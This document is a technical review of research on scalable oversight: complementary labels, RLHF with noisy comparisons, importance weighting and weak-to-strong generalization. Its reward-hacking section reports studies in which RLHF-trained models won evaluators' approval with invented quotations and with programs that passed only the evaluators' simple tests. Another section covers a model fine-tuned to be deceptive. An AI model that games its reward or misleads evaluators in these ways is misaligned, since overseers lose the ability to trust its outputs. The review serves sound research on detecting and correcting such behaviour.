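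The table gives the estimated accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the average standard error of a single run in brackets. The clean sample had 300 questions, or 120 for GPQA.

| Labels used | MMLU-Pro | MedQA | GPQA | MATH | MATH, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | 78.3 (2.4) | 92.9 (1.5) | 64.2 (4.4) | 47.6 (2.9) | 84.9 (2.1) |
| Equally many complementary labels | 77.0 (8.0) | 92.7 (2.7) | 59.2 (9.4) | 48.4 (7.7) | 80.4 (5.0) |
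| Enough complementary labels to match the precision of the clean sample | 75.7 (2.5) | 90.6 (1.7) | 63.7 (4.3) | 41.1 (2.9) | 81.4 (2.3) |
| Clean sample plus $K-1$ times as many complementary labels, inverse-variance weights | 78.0 (1.8) | 91.9 (1.1) | 65.1 (3.3) | 44.9 (2.4) | 83.9 (1.6) |
| All clean labels in the data set | 78.0 | 92.7 | 59.5 | 44.2 | 83.9 |

The standard errors match the formula's predictions. On MMLU-Pro, about 11 complementary labels are as useful as one clean label, so adding 2,700 complementary labels to the 300 clean ones helped about as much as adding 240 more clean labels. The weighted estimate was on average 1.4 points from the accuracy on the whole data set, compared with 1.9 for the clean sample alone. With only three runs, this half-point difference is weak evidence that the weighted estimate is better, and on GPQA the clean sample alone was slightly closer.

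Two further data sets have options that correspond to fields of expertise. EDINET-Bench contains Japanese companies' financial reports, which the model has to assign to one of 16 industries. Medical Abstracts contains summaries of medical papers, which it has to sort by type of disease. An analyst who covers car makers, for example, could say that a report does not come from one.

EDINET-Bench has 496 reports, and the published standard errors correspond to 31 "yes" answers, which give clean labels, and 465 "no" answers, which only exclude a label. At an accuracy of about 20%, the 465 exclusions carry as much information as six or seven clean labels. The exclusions alone gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a standard error of 16.5 points. The 31 clean labels gave 19.4% with a standard error of 7.1 points, and combining the two gave 18.0% with a standard error of 6.5 points. Almost all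 the information therefore came from the one question in sixteen that happened to reach the right analyst. With 3,269 reports, the combined estimate was 22.6%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. On Medical Abstracts, where the model was right about 70% of the time, the exclusions contributed much more, lowering the standard error from 1.0 to 0.7 points.

### Which specialist to ask

An evaluator who wants to know the accuracy of one particular system can measure it more efficiently by choosing the specialist based on the system's answer. If the system answers "car maker", the evaluator can ask the car analyst instead of a random one. A "yes" means the system is right and a "no" means it is wrong, so each question gives as much information as a clean label. On the 496 reports, the standard error would be about 1.8 points instead of 6.5. This requires no more from the specialists than the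 random protocol does, since both rely on them to recognize the answer in their own field and reject the others.

Labels for random questions also do not depend on any system's answers, so the evaluator can reuse them for the next system. The specialists cannot guess what the AI answered and let that influence them. These advantages may not justify the cost for a one-off evaluation, but they matter more when an evaluator compares hundreds of systems on the same questions, as in the third experiment.

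### Complementary labels as a training signal

ADAS and AFlow are programs in which a language model designs workflows, which are sequences of prompts and model calls that answer a question. The program scores each workflow on a validation set, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. The score normally requires clean labels. Yin and colleagues instead computed it from complementary labels, using 88 validation questions for GPQA and 120 each for MATH and Medical Abstracts. They then tested the best workflow on other questions, 458 for GPQA and 800 for each of the other two datasets.

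They tried two scores, $q$ itself and the accuracy estimated from it. The table shows the test accuracies in percent.

| Data | ADAS, scored by $q$ | ADAS, scored by estimated accuracy | AFlow, scored by $q$ | AFlow, scored by estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| MATH | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

For their main comparison, Yin and colleagues used the better result in each case. On that basis, both programs beat seven human-designed workflows, including chain-of-thought prompting and a debate between models.

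However, the two scores should give the same winner. The estimated accuracy is $(K-1)q - (K-2)$, which rises whenever $q$ rises, so both scores rank workflows in the same order. With four options, workflows with a $q$ of 0.82 and 0.80 have estimated accuracies of 46% and 40%. Yin and colleagues attribute the differences in the table to variance, which the formula multiplies by $(K-1)^2$. But in this example the formula triples both the standard error and the gap between the two workflows, so the better one is no harder to find.

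The differences must have other causes. Language models give different outputs each time, so two searches using the same score would also end with different results. Both programs also show past scores to the model that proposes new workflows, and it may propose different ones when shown 82% than when shown 46%. Either way, the six-point gap between the two ADAS searches on Medical Abstracts suggests how much the result can vary for reasons unrelated to label quality. Reporting only the better of two such searches makes the method look better than a user should expect.

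The signal is also weak. At an accuracy of 47%, an estimate from 88 complementary labels has a standard error of about 12 points. The search may still have learned something from it, since all workflows are tested on the same questions and some of the noise cancels when the program compares them. But the workflows designed by people went through no search, so some of the searched workflows' advantage may come from trying many designs. Running the same searches several times with clean labels, and again with random scores, would show how much the complementary labels contributed.

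On Medical Abstracts, the best workflow ADAS found first lists the medical principles in an abstract and then uses the list to classify it. AFlow's best workflow writes a review, generates several answers and picks the most consistent one. Yin and colleagues credit the partial feedback with shaping these steps, but a language model asked to design workflows might well propose the same steps whatever score was used to evaluate the workflows.

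### What real specialists might do

No experts took part in these experiments; a program generated the exclusions from the true answers. Yin and colleagues say that collecting tasks beyond human ability would have been too expensive, and they present the financial and medical tests as a proof of concept. The simulated specialists never made mistakes, and the program chose the excluded options uniformly. The tests therefore check the algebra and the size of the sampling error, which the proofs had already established, but not whether real specialists would meet the assumptions.

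The tasks were also easier to check than the ones the method is meant for. Most people can probably tell a car maker's annual report from a bank's. In the four general question sets, the options do not belong to different fields of expertise. For example, the options for a MATH problem may be five numbers.

Occasional random mistakes by experts would do limited harm. If specialists fail to recognize the right answer in their own field 10% of the time, the accuracy estimated from complementary labels with four options would be about 73% for a system whose true accuracy is 80%. The estimates for all systems would fall by roughly the same proportion, so a comparison would still rank them correctly.

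Experts' mistakes are much more serious when they occur on the same questions that the system gets wrong. Suppose the system is wrong on 20% of questions and each time picks an option so plausible that the specialist for it doesn't rule it out. The system then never picks an excluded option, so $q$ and the accuracy estimated from it are both 100%. If the specialists for the right answers recognize them, the estimate from the clean labels will still be 80%, so comparing the two estimates before averaging them will reveal the problem. But if those specialists miss the difficult cases too and confirm only the easy ones, both estimates will be 100%. The same problem arises with the faint X-rays, which both the reader and the classifier miss.

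Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that their fields may overlap. They suggest that existing versions of complementary-label learning, which handle biased labels, wrong labels, or labels that rule out several answers at once, could make the framework more robust. Most of that work concerns training a classifier, though, and would have to be adapted to estimate accuracy. Correcting for bias with a transition matrix also requires some clean labels, which specialists can supply only for questions where they recognize the answer. Easy questions with known answers could be used to measure how often a specialist is wrong, but this would probably underestimate the error rate on hard questions.

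The restriction to multiple choice is harder to remove. Yin and colleagues argue that many open-ended problems can take this form, such as finding a fault in a large software product when nobody knows the cause but engineers can rule out the components they are responsible for. This works if the fault lies in a single component. If two components fail only in combination, each team may truthfully report that its own part works. Teams also have a reason to say that a fault is someone else's. Other tasks have no natural list of options. A reviewer who finds a mistake in a long proof rules out only that proof, leaving infinitely many other possible answers.

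Yin and colleagues acknowledge that complementary labels may be scarce or ill-defined for open-ended problems. They also say that neither kind of label is meaningful if people can no longer give feedback and the boundary of what counts as correct becomes blurred. In their ethics statement, they add that a system that behaves strategically could create a false sense of safety, a risk they say is not specific to their approach.

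### Other ways to combine partial competence

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a different division of labour with real people. The task was to decide whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater with a search engine got 87.7% of 1,918 sentences right, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a vote among several of them. The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that matched the most common one.

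Whenever the confidence was 62% or less, Jain and colleagues used the human vote instead. This applied to 280 sentences, on which people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because they picked the threshold from the range that worked best on the same sentences.

When raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict as well made them follow the AI when it was wrong. In a later round, with more practised raters, accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence then made no significant difference, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

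This approach uses people where they know more than the AI, and it doesn't need questions with a fixed set of specialist fields. But it relies on the AI's confidence to identify where people know more. From the published accuracies, the AI made about 125 of its 236 mistakes on sentences where its confidence was high, so no person's judgment could correct them. The random questions of Yin and colleagues would include such cases in proportion to how common they are, but would only measure the mistakes, not fix them.

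In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) ask people for input before the model starts work. Their test case is a non-programmer who wants a website. The system breaks the request into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to answer "don't know" or "don't care". The experiment follows the "sandwich" design, in which a capable model sits between a non-expert who supervises it and an expert who only judges the result.

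When Gemini 2.5 Pro planned 37 websites, the final plans met 36% of the user's requirements with free conversation and 55% with the decision tree, a 54% relative improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight. However, Google's own coding tool reached 46% without any conversation, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the tree beat the equivalent tool by only 62% to 60%. In these tests, another language model played the users and could see the full list of requirements. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulation against real users, but people who have never thought about half of their requirements might do worse.

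*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses no human judgments. Its method comes from economic research on how to elicit honest answers. A small model estimates the probability of another system's answer, first without and then with the answer under evaluation as a hint. The score is the increase in log-probability, so a rise from 40% to 80% earns $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Honest and informative answers tend to raise the estimate more.

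The small model needs very little knowledge. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to be deceptive, then used a model with 0.135 billion to train it and recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost. Judging answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, but the prediction score became more reliable as the size gap widened.

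The theorem guarantees that each model does best by reporting what it believes, provided that all the models share the same background beliefs or that the pool of models is large and varied. An honest answer can still be wrong, and if all the models have learned the same mistake, one model's mistaken answer helps to predict the others' answers just as well as a correct one would.

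## Training language models on unreliable human feedback

Most of the human feedback used to train language models consists of comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Comparing answers is easier than writing a good one, but a comparison can be as wrong as any other label.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

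1. Developers train a pretrained language model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. This step is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose between them. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that its scores predict the choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, until its answers get higher scores.

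The reward model $R$ usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_0) = \sigma\big(R(a_1) - R(a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have the same score, people should choose each half the time. If one scores 0.85 higher, they should choose it 70% of the time, and if it scores 2.2 higher, 90% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to minimize cross-entropy on the observed choices.

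In the third step, developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model. Developers usually train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It reads a reward off the language model itself,

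$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the fine-tuned model it started from. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more probable. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains on the collected comparisons, so the model never has to write new answers during training.

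Human mistakes enter both methods through the comparisons. Random mistakes do limited harm. If people pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, regardless of what the answers are, a true preference of 90% appears as $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 74\%$. The score difference shrinks from 2.2 to 1.05, but the better answer still has the higher score. If raters consistently favour long or confident answers, however, the worse answer can get the higher score.

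RLHF has a further problem even when every comparison is correct. The reward model is trained only on answers from the fine-tuned model, and the policy soon produces different ones. The scores keep rising while the quality of the answers, as people would judge it, stagnates or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors.

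### Importance weighting

Importance weighting rests on one identity. If the data come from $p_0$ and the loss $\ell$ matters under $p_1$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x)\right].$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model writes plain summaries 80% of the time and detailed ones 20% of the time, while the trained policy does the reverse. If the reward model misjudges 5% of plain summaries and 30% of detailed ones, its error rate is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 30 = 10\%$ on the fine-tuned model's summaries and 25% on the policy's.

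The error rate can be estimated without collecting new summaries by weighting the old ones. Each plain summary gets the weight $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and each detailed one $0.8/0.2 = 4$. Among 1,000 old summaries, the 800 plain ones then count as 200 and the 200 detailed ones as 800, and the weighted error rate is 25%.

The weights make the estimate less precise, because 200 summaries now supply most of it. A common rule of thumb divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, which makes the 1,000 weighted summaries equivalent to about 308 unweighted ones. If the old model had written only ten detailed summaries and 99% of the policy's were detailed, the 1,000 would be equivalent to about ten. If the old model had written no detailed summaries, weighting could not correct for their absence.

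*Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024) cites two 2007 papers by Sugiyama and colleagues for the usual procedure of estimating the weights and then training on the weighted loss. The team's two recent methods for language models differ mainly in where the weights come from.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats overoptimization as a distribution shift. If a reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere, training finds the best fit on the fine-tuned model's answers. That fit is generally not the best one for the current policy's answers, and collecting more comparisons of the fine-tuned model's answers does not change this.

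Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with weights that make them stand in for comparisons of the policy's own answers. Language models compute the probability of every answer they write, so the weights need no estimation. If $\pi^1$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi^i$ the current policy, a pair with preferred answer $a_w$ and rejected answer $a_l$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi^1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi^1(a_l \mid s)},$$

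where $s$ is the prompt. The chance that a person prefers $a_w$ to $a_l$ is the same in both distributions, so it cancels. The weights therefore change how much a comparison counts but cannot tell whether it was right.

Retraining after every update of the policy would take too much computation, so the algorithm works in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons, with weights for the current policy. In the first round, all weights are 1.
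2. Train the policy on about 100,000 samples with this reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the round instead of the original fine-tuned model.
3. Reset the optimizer and the value function, which is PPO's running estimate of how much reward to expect, because both belong to the old reward model.
4. Repeat, usually for two or three rounds.

Ackermann and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with four hidden units. With ordinary PPO, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the weighted method came close to the best policy in three rounds.

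Their language-model experiments used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. Instead of people, a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters judged 278,496 pairs of answers and later scored the results. It always chose the answer it scored higher, so the comparisons contained no random mistakes, and the experiments test policy drift separately from label noise. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which this judge preferred a model's answer to a reference answer.

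| Task and model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | PPO | Reward model retrained, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO, a variant, in place of PPO) | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
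| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are large on summaries and about three points on the chatbot task, and only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the comparisons instead of the large reward model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

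Ackermann and colleagues also tested an older alternative, which retrains the reward model on the policy's new answers with guessed labels. To guess the labels, the method generates ten answers per prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats an answer from the largest group as the preferred one. It did worse than PPO in three of four tests, which suggests that guessed judgments of new answers are less useful than real judgments of old ones.

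### How much the weights do

The weights in these experiments were almost equal. If the policy makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in two 50-token summaries 10% more probable, the exact weight of the pair is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and a few such pairs would dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the retrained model approaches the best available one as the number of comparisons grows, but the error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

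They therefore replace the ratio of the new probability to the old one, $p_1/p_0$, by

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{0.9\,p_0 + 0.1\,p_1}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction cannot exceed 10, so the weight cannot exceed $10^{0.001} = 1.002$. The pair above gets this maximum, and a pair that the policy is 14,000 times less likely to write gets 0.991. These weights differ by about 1%, although the exact weights would differ by a factor of nearly 200 million.

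Such weights seem unlikely to make a reward model much more accurate, and an ablation that added parts of the method one at a time suggests that much of the gain comes from elsewhere. In a single run, PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty after each round, while keeping the old reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so the new reference point supplied about two thirds of the improvement. Weakening the penalty in PPO did not match the full method, so where the penalty is centred seems to matter.

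The remaining four points could come from the weights, the resets, or a fresh reward model whose errors the policy has not yet learned to exploit. Retraining the reward model with all weights equal to 1 would separate these explanations. Runs with less flattening do not identify the cause. With no mixing in the denominator, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, which looks more like variation between runs than a trend.

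Importance weights may also be ineffective in large networks generally. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reviews findings that the weights can have no effect on networks that fit their training data perfectly under cross-entropy, the loss that reward models use. A network that can bring the loss on every example close to zero has little need to fit some examples at the expense of others. The paper shows that a loss with a heavier tail, which falls more slowly on examples the network already gets right, restores the effect of the weights.

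### Weighting comparisons for the people who will use the model

The shift can also come from outside the training process, when a developer trains a model on one population's preferences and deploys it to another. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to this case. Its method, IW-DPO, allows the prompts, answers and preference labels to change together, and the developer doesn't have to specify which changed.

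The ratio of the two distributions is unknown here, so the method estimates it from a small set of comparisons collected after deployment. This set is too small to estimate the probability of whole conversations, so IW-DPO first condenses each comparison to one or two numbers, either its current DPO loss or the rewards that the model implies for the two answers. A standard density-ratio estimator then compares how often each value occurs in the deployment and training sets. If 30% of the deployment comparisons have a loss near 0.5 but only 10% of the training comparisons do, training comparisons with that loss get a weight of about 3. The model then trains on the weighted DPO loss.

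These weights can correct for changed labels, unlike the weights for reward models. Suppose half the training labels come from people who prefer answer A to answer B 30% of the time, and half from the target population, which prefers A 90% of the time. The mixed data then favour A in 60% of cases. Giving labels that favour A a weight of $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ and the others a weight of $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$ restores the 90%. The team's weighted training on noisy class labels makes the same correction, but with a transition matrix instead of a small trusted sample.

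Condensing loses information, though, so two comparisons with the same loss get the same weight even if only one is relevant to the new users. Lodkaew and colleagues report that the version with two rewards separates useful from useless comparisons more clearly, and that the choice of density-ratio estimator made no significant difference.

They simulated three shifts. In the first, the training data mixed helpful answers that were harmless with helpful answers that were harmful, and the test favoured harmless ones. In the second, the training data mixed science with science fiction, and the test was about science. In the third, the training data mixed preference labels from American and Indian culture, and the test used the Indian ones. Overall, IW-DPO improved the win rate over plain DPO by about 4%. It helped least in the cultural test, the case closest to learning from wrong labels, because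 there the labels themselves differed. Performance also fell as the shift became more severe.

The method assumes that the training data cover everything that occurs in deployment. It can give more weight to harmless answers in the training data but cannot supply them if there are none. It also treats the labels in the small deployment set as correct. If the people who label that set are easy to mislead, the weights will steer the model towards answers that mislead them.

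### When training rewards misleading answers

RIKEN AIP's March 2026 poster describes reward hacking as a covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the right label for each input stays the same. This covers a reward model that no longer predicts what people prefer, but not one that accurately predicts people's judgments when those judgments are wrong.

Suppose evaluators approve 70% of wrong answers that include an invented quotation and 20% of those that don't. Before training, one wrong answer in ten includes such a quotation, so evaluators approve 25% of wrong answers. Training rewards approval, and afterwards nine in ten wrong answers include an invented quotation, so evaluators approve 65%, although neither their judgment nor the reward model has changed. Perfect importance weights would only make the reward model predict these mistaken approvals more accurately.

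*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this effect in people, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO on ordinary training signals, without trying to make them deceptive.

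For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

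They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct verdicts. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

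| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time, and the evaluators in the first row did worse than that after RLHF. They took at least as much care as before. They used the full three minutes per question both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and tested them more thoroughly. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more mistakes after RLHF,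 depending on the training signal.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and had more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics in a made-up quotation. Its wrong programs often passed all of the evaluators' tests, which the model had never seen. These programs also had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so the evaluators had to rely on testing instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

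When Wen and colleagues trained on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often. The misleading behavior therefore seems to come from flaws in the training signal rather than from reinforcement learning itself. They also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Such probes had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here they did little better than chance.

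The evaluators had three minutes, too little time to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. Even before RLHF, their verdicts on the question-answering task were only slightly better than guessing. More time might have reduced the effect, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' ability. They expect the result to extend to other tasks but tested only these two.

The methods in the earlier sections are hard to apply here because the evaluators' error rate depends on the model being trained. Suppose a developer measures before RLHF that evaluators approve 80% of correct answers and 41% of wrong ones, and uses these figures to correct later approval rates, as a class-level transition matrix would. After RLHF, evaluators still approve 80% of correct answers but now approve 65% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time then gets 72.5% approval, and the correction gives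 an estimated accuracy of $(72.5-41)/(80-41)$, or about 81%. The developer would have to measure the error rates again after each round of training, which requires someone who can recognize the right answers.

### Correcting the demonstrations

Another response is to reduce the comparisons' influence on the model. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (ICLR 2025) considers the case where both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. According to the paper, a strong DPO penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model keeps the policy close to a model that learned from poor demonstrations, while a weak penalty lets the policy overoptimize against mistaken comparisons.

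Iterative label refinement uses the comparisons to correct the training data. A model proposes an alternative to each demonstration, and an evaluator compares the two. If the alternative wins, it replaces the demonstration. Developers then train a new model from scratch on the revised set and repeat the process. The new model can differ greatly from the old one because no penalty keeps them close, but it is trained only to imitate the demonstrations, not to produce answers that score well. According to the paper, the method beat DPO both when a language model was the unreliable supervisor and when people worked under time limits.

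A small calculation may explain why the method tolerates random mistakes. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations and, independently, 65% of the alternatives are right, and the evaluator picks the right one 70% of the time when only one is right. Both are right in 39% of cases and exactly one in 47%, so the revised set is $39 + 0.7 \times 47 = 72\%$ right. Even an evaluator who chooses at random gives a set that is 62.5% right. But an evaluator who prefers the wrong answer in 60% of the cases where only one is right lowers the figure to 58%, below the original 60%.

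The method therefore does not remove the problem of convincing wrong answers, but it probably slows it. Nothing in the training pushes the model to find such answers, and a mistaken comparison spoils one demonstration instead of creating a reward that the policy can exploit everywhere. The calculation also needs alternatives at least about as good as the demonstrations they replace, so it depends on a strong model outperforming its weak supervisor.

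### Modelling what evaluators believe

In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) keep the mistaken feedback and try to interpret it. An evaluator who approves a broken program usually does so because she believes it works, not because she wants broken programs. If developers knew what she believed, they could still infer what she values from her approval.

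Suppose an AI agent installs software and reports back, and the evaluator scores the report by how good she expects the result to be. One report convinces her that the installation worked with 90% probability, and she gives it 9 points. Another leaves her at 20%, and she gives it 2. If $v_s$ is the value she puts on success and $v_f$ on failure, then

$$0.9\,v_s + 0.1\,v_f = 9 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2\,v_s + 0.8\,v_f = 2,$$

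so success is worth 10 points to her and failure nothing. If the first installation had in fact failed, ordinary reward modelling would still give it 9 points, while this calculation gives it 0. The algebra is the same as for training on two unlabelled sets with different known class priors, with her beliefs in place of the priors.

It also fails in the same way when both reports leave the evaluator equally confident, because the equations then cannot separate the two values, however many scores she gives. Lang and Forré analyse when such ambiguity remains. The estimated values can also be wrong if the developer misjudges her beliefs. If the second report actually left her 50% confident and she gave it 5 points, a developer who assumed 20% would conclude that failure is worth about 3.9 points to her.

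Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every action of a complex system, so Lang and Forré define a weaker requirement, "belief model covering", which reduces the need for an exact model of the evaluator. They suggest, in a proposal they call preliminary, that the internal representations of an adapted foundation model might mimic what evaluators believe. The model would have to represent both what the AI did and what a person would wrongly conclude from seeing it. Such a model could also help an AI system mislead people, so developers would have to keep it out of the reward.

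## Weak-to-strong generalization compared with noisy-label learning

Iterative label refinement works only if a strong model can outperform the unreliable supervisor that trained it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this is possible in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), using a small language model in place of human supervisors and a large one in place of a superhuman system.

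### The experiment and its results

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the small model on one half of a data set with clean labels, then use it to label the other half.
2. Fine-tune the large model, called the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on clean labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best that the large model can do on the task.

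If the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has covered half the distance. Burns and colleagues call this share the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}} = \frac{75-60}{90-60} = 0.5.$$

At 0, the student is no better than its supervisor. At 1, the supervisor's mistakes have cost nothing.

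Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested them on three kinds of task: 22 public language benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and the comparisons on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models. They also ran a smaller test on photographs.

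| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of intermediate models |
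| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra pretraining on the answers, by roughly 10 to 20 points |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 58% and 42% for two students | Not tried |

Students trained only to copy their supervisors outperformed them in nearly every setting. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align models today. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

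In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, and some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A chain of models, each labelling data for a somewhat larger one, reduced this problem. The chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

The GPT-4 models in the other tests had probably been trained on text much like the benchmark questions, so their knowledge may have been easier to draw out than knowledge nobody has written down. Burns and colleagues therefore used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs, and trained linear classifiers on those labels using features from DINO, a model trained on unlabeled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The two student classifiers reached 60.7% and 64.2%, with ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%.

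### The confidence loss

Plain training rewards the student for copying the weak labels, mistakes included. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, $f_w(x)$ is the weak model's probability that the answer is "yes", $f(x)$ is the student's, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's answer, which is 1 if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise.

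If the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 70%, plain training pulls the student down to 20%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the student becomes more confident in its answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value for smaller students, the target is 0.6, which moves the student partway toward the weak label. Training starts at $\alpha = 0$ and raises it over the first fifth of the run, so the student can learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions can outweigh them.

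Choosing the threshold $t$ again requires the class prior. Burns and colleagues set $t$ so that exactly half of each batch rounds to "yes", because they had balanced their data sets. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the share of "yes" labels from the weak model's predictions, but a weak model that misses most of the faint pneumonias would give too low a share.

The loss gave slightly worse results than plain training when the student was small. It also needs a task with few possible answers, so it doesn't work for most of what people ask language models to do.

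### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning. They say it differs from most of that work in that the student is far more capable than its teacher, and the teacher's errors depend on the individual example, which makes them much harder to handle than uniform noise.

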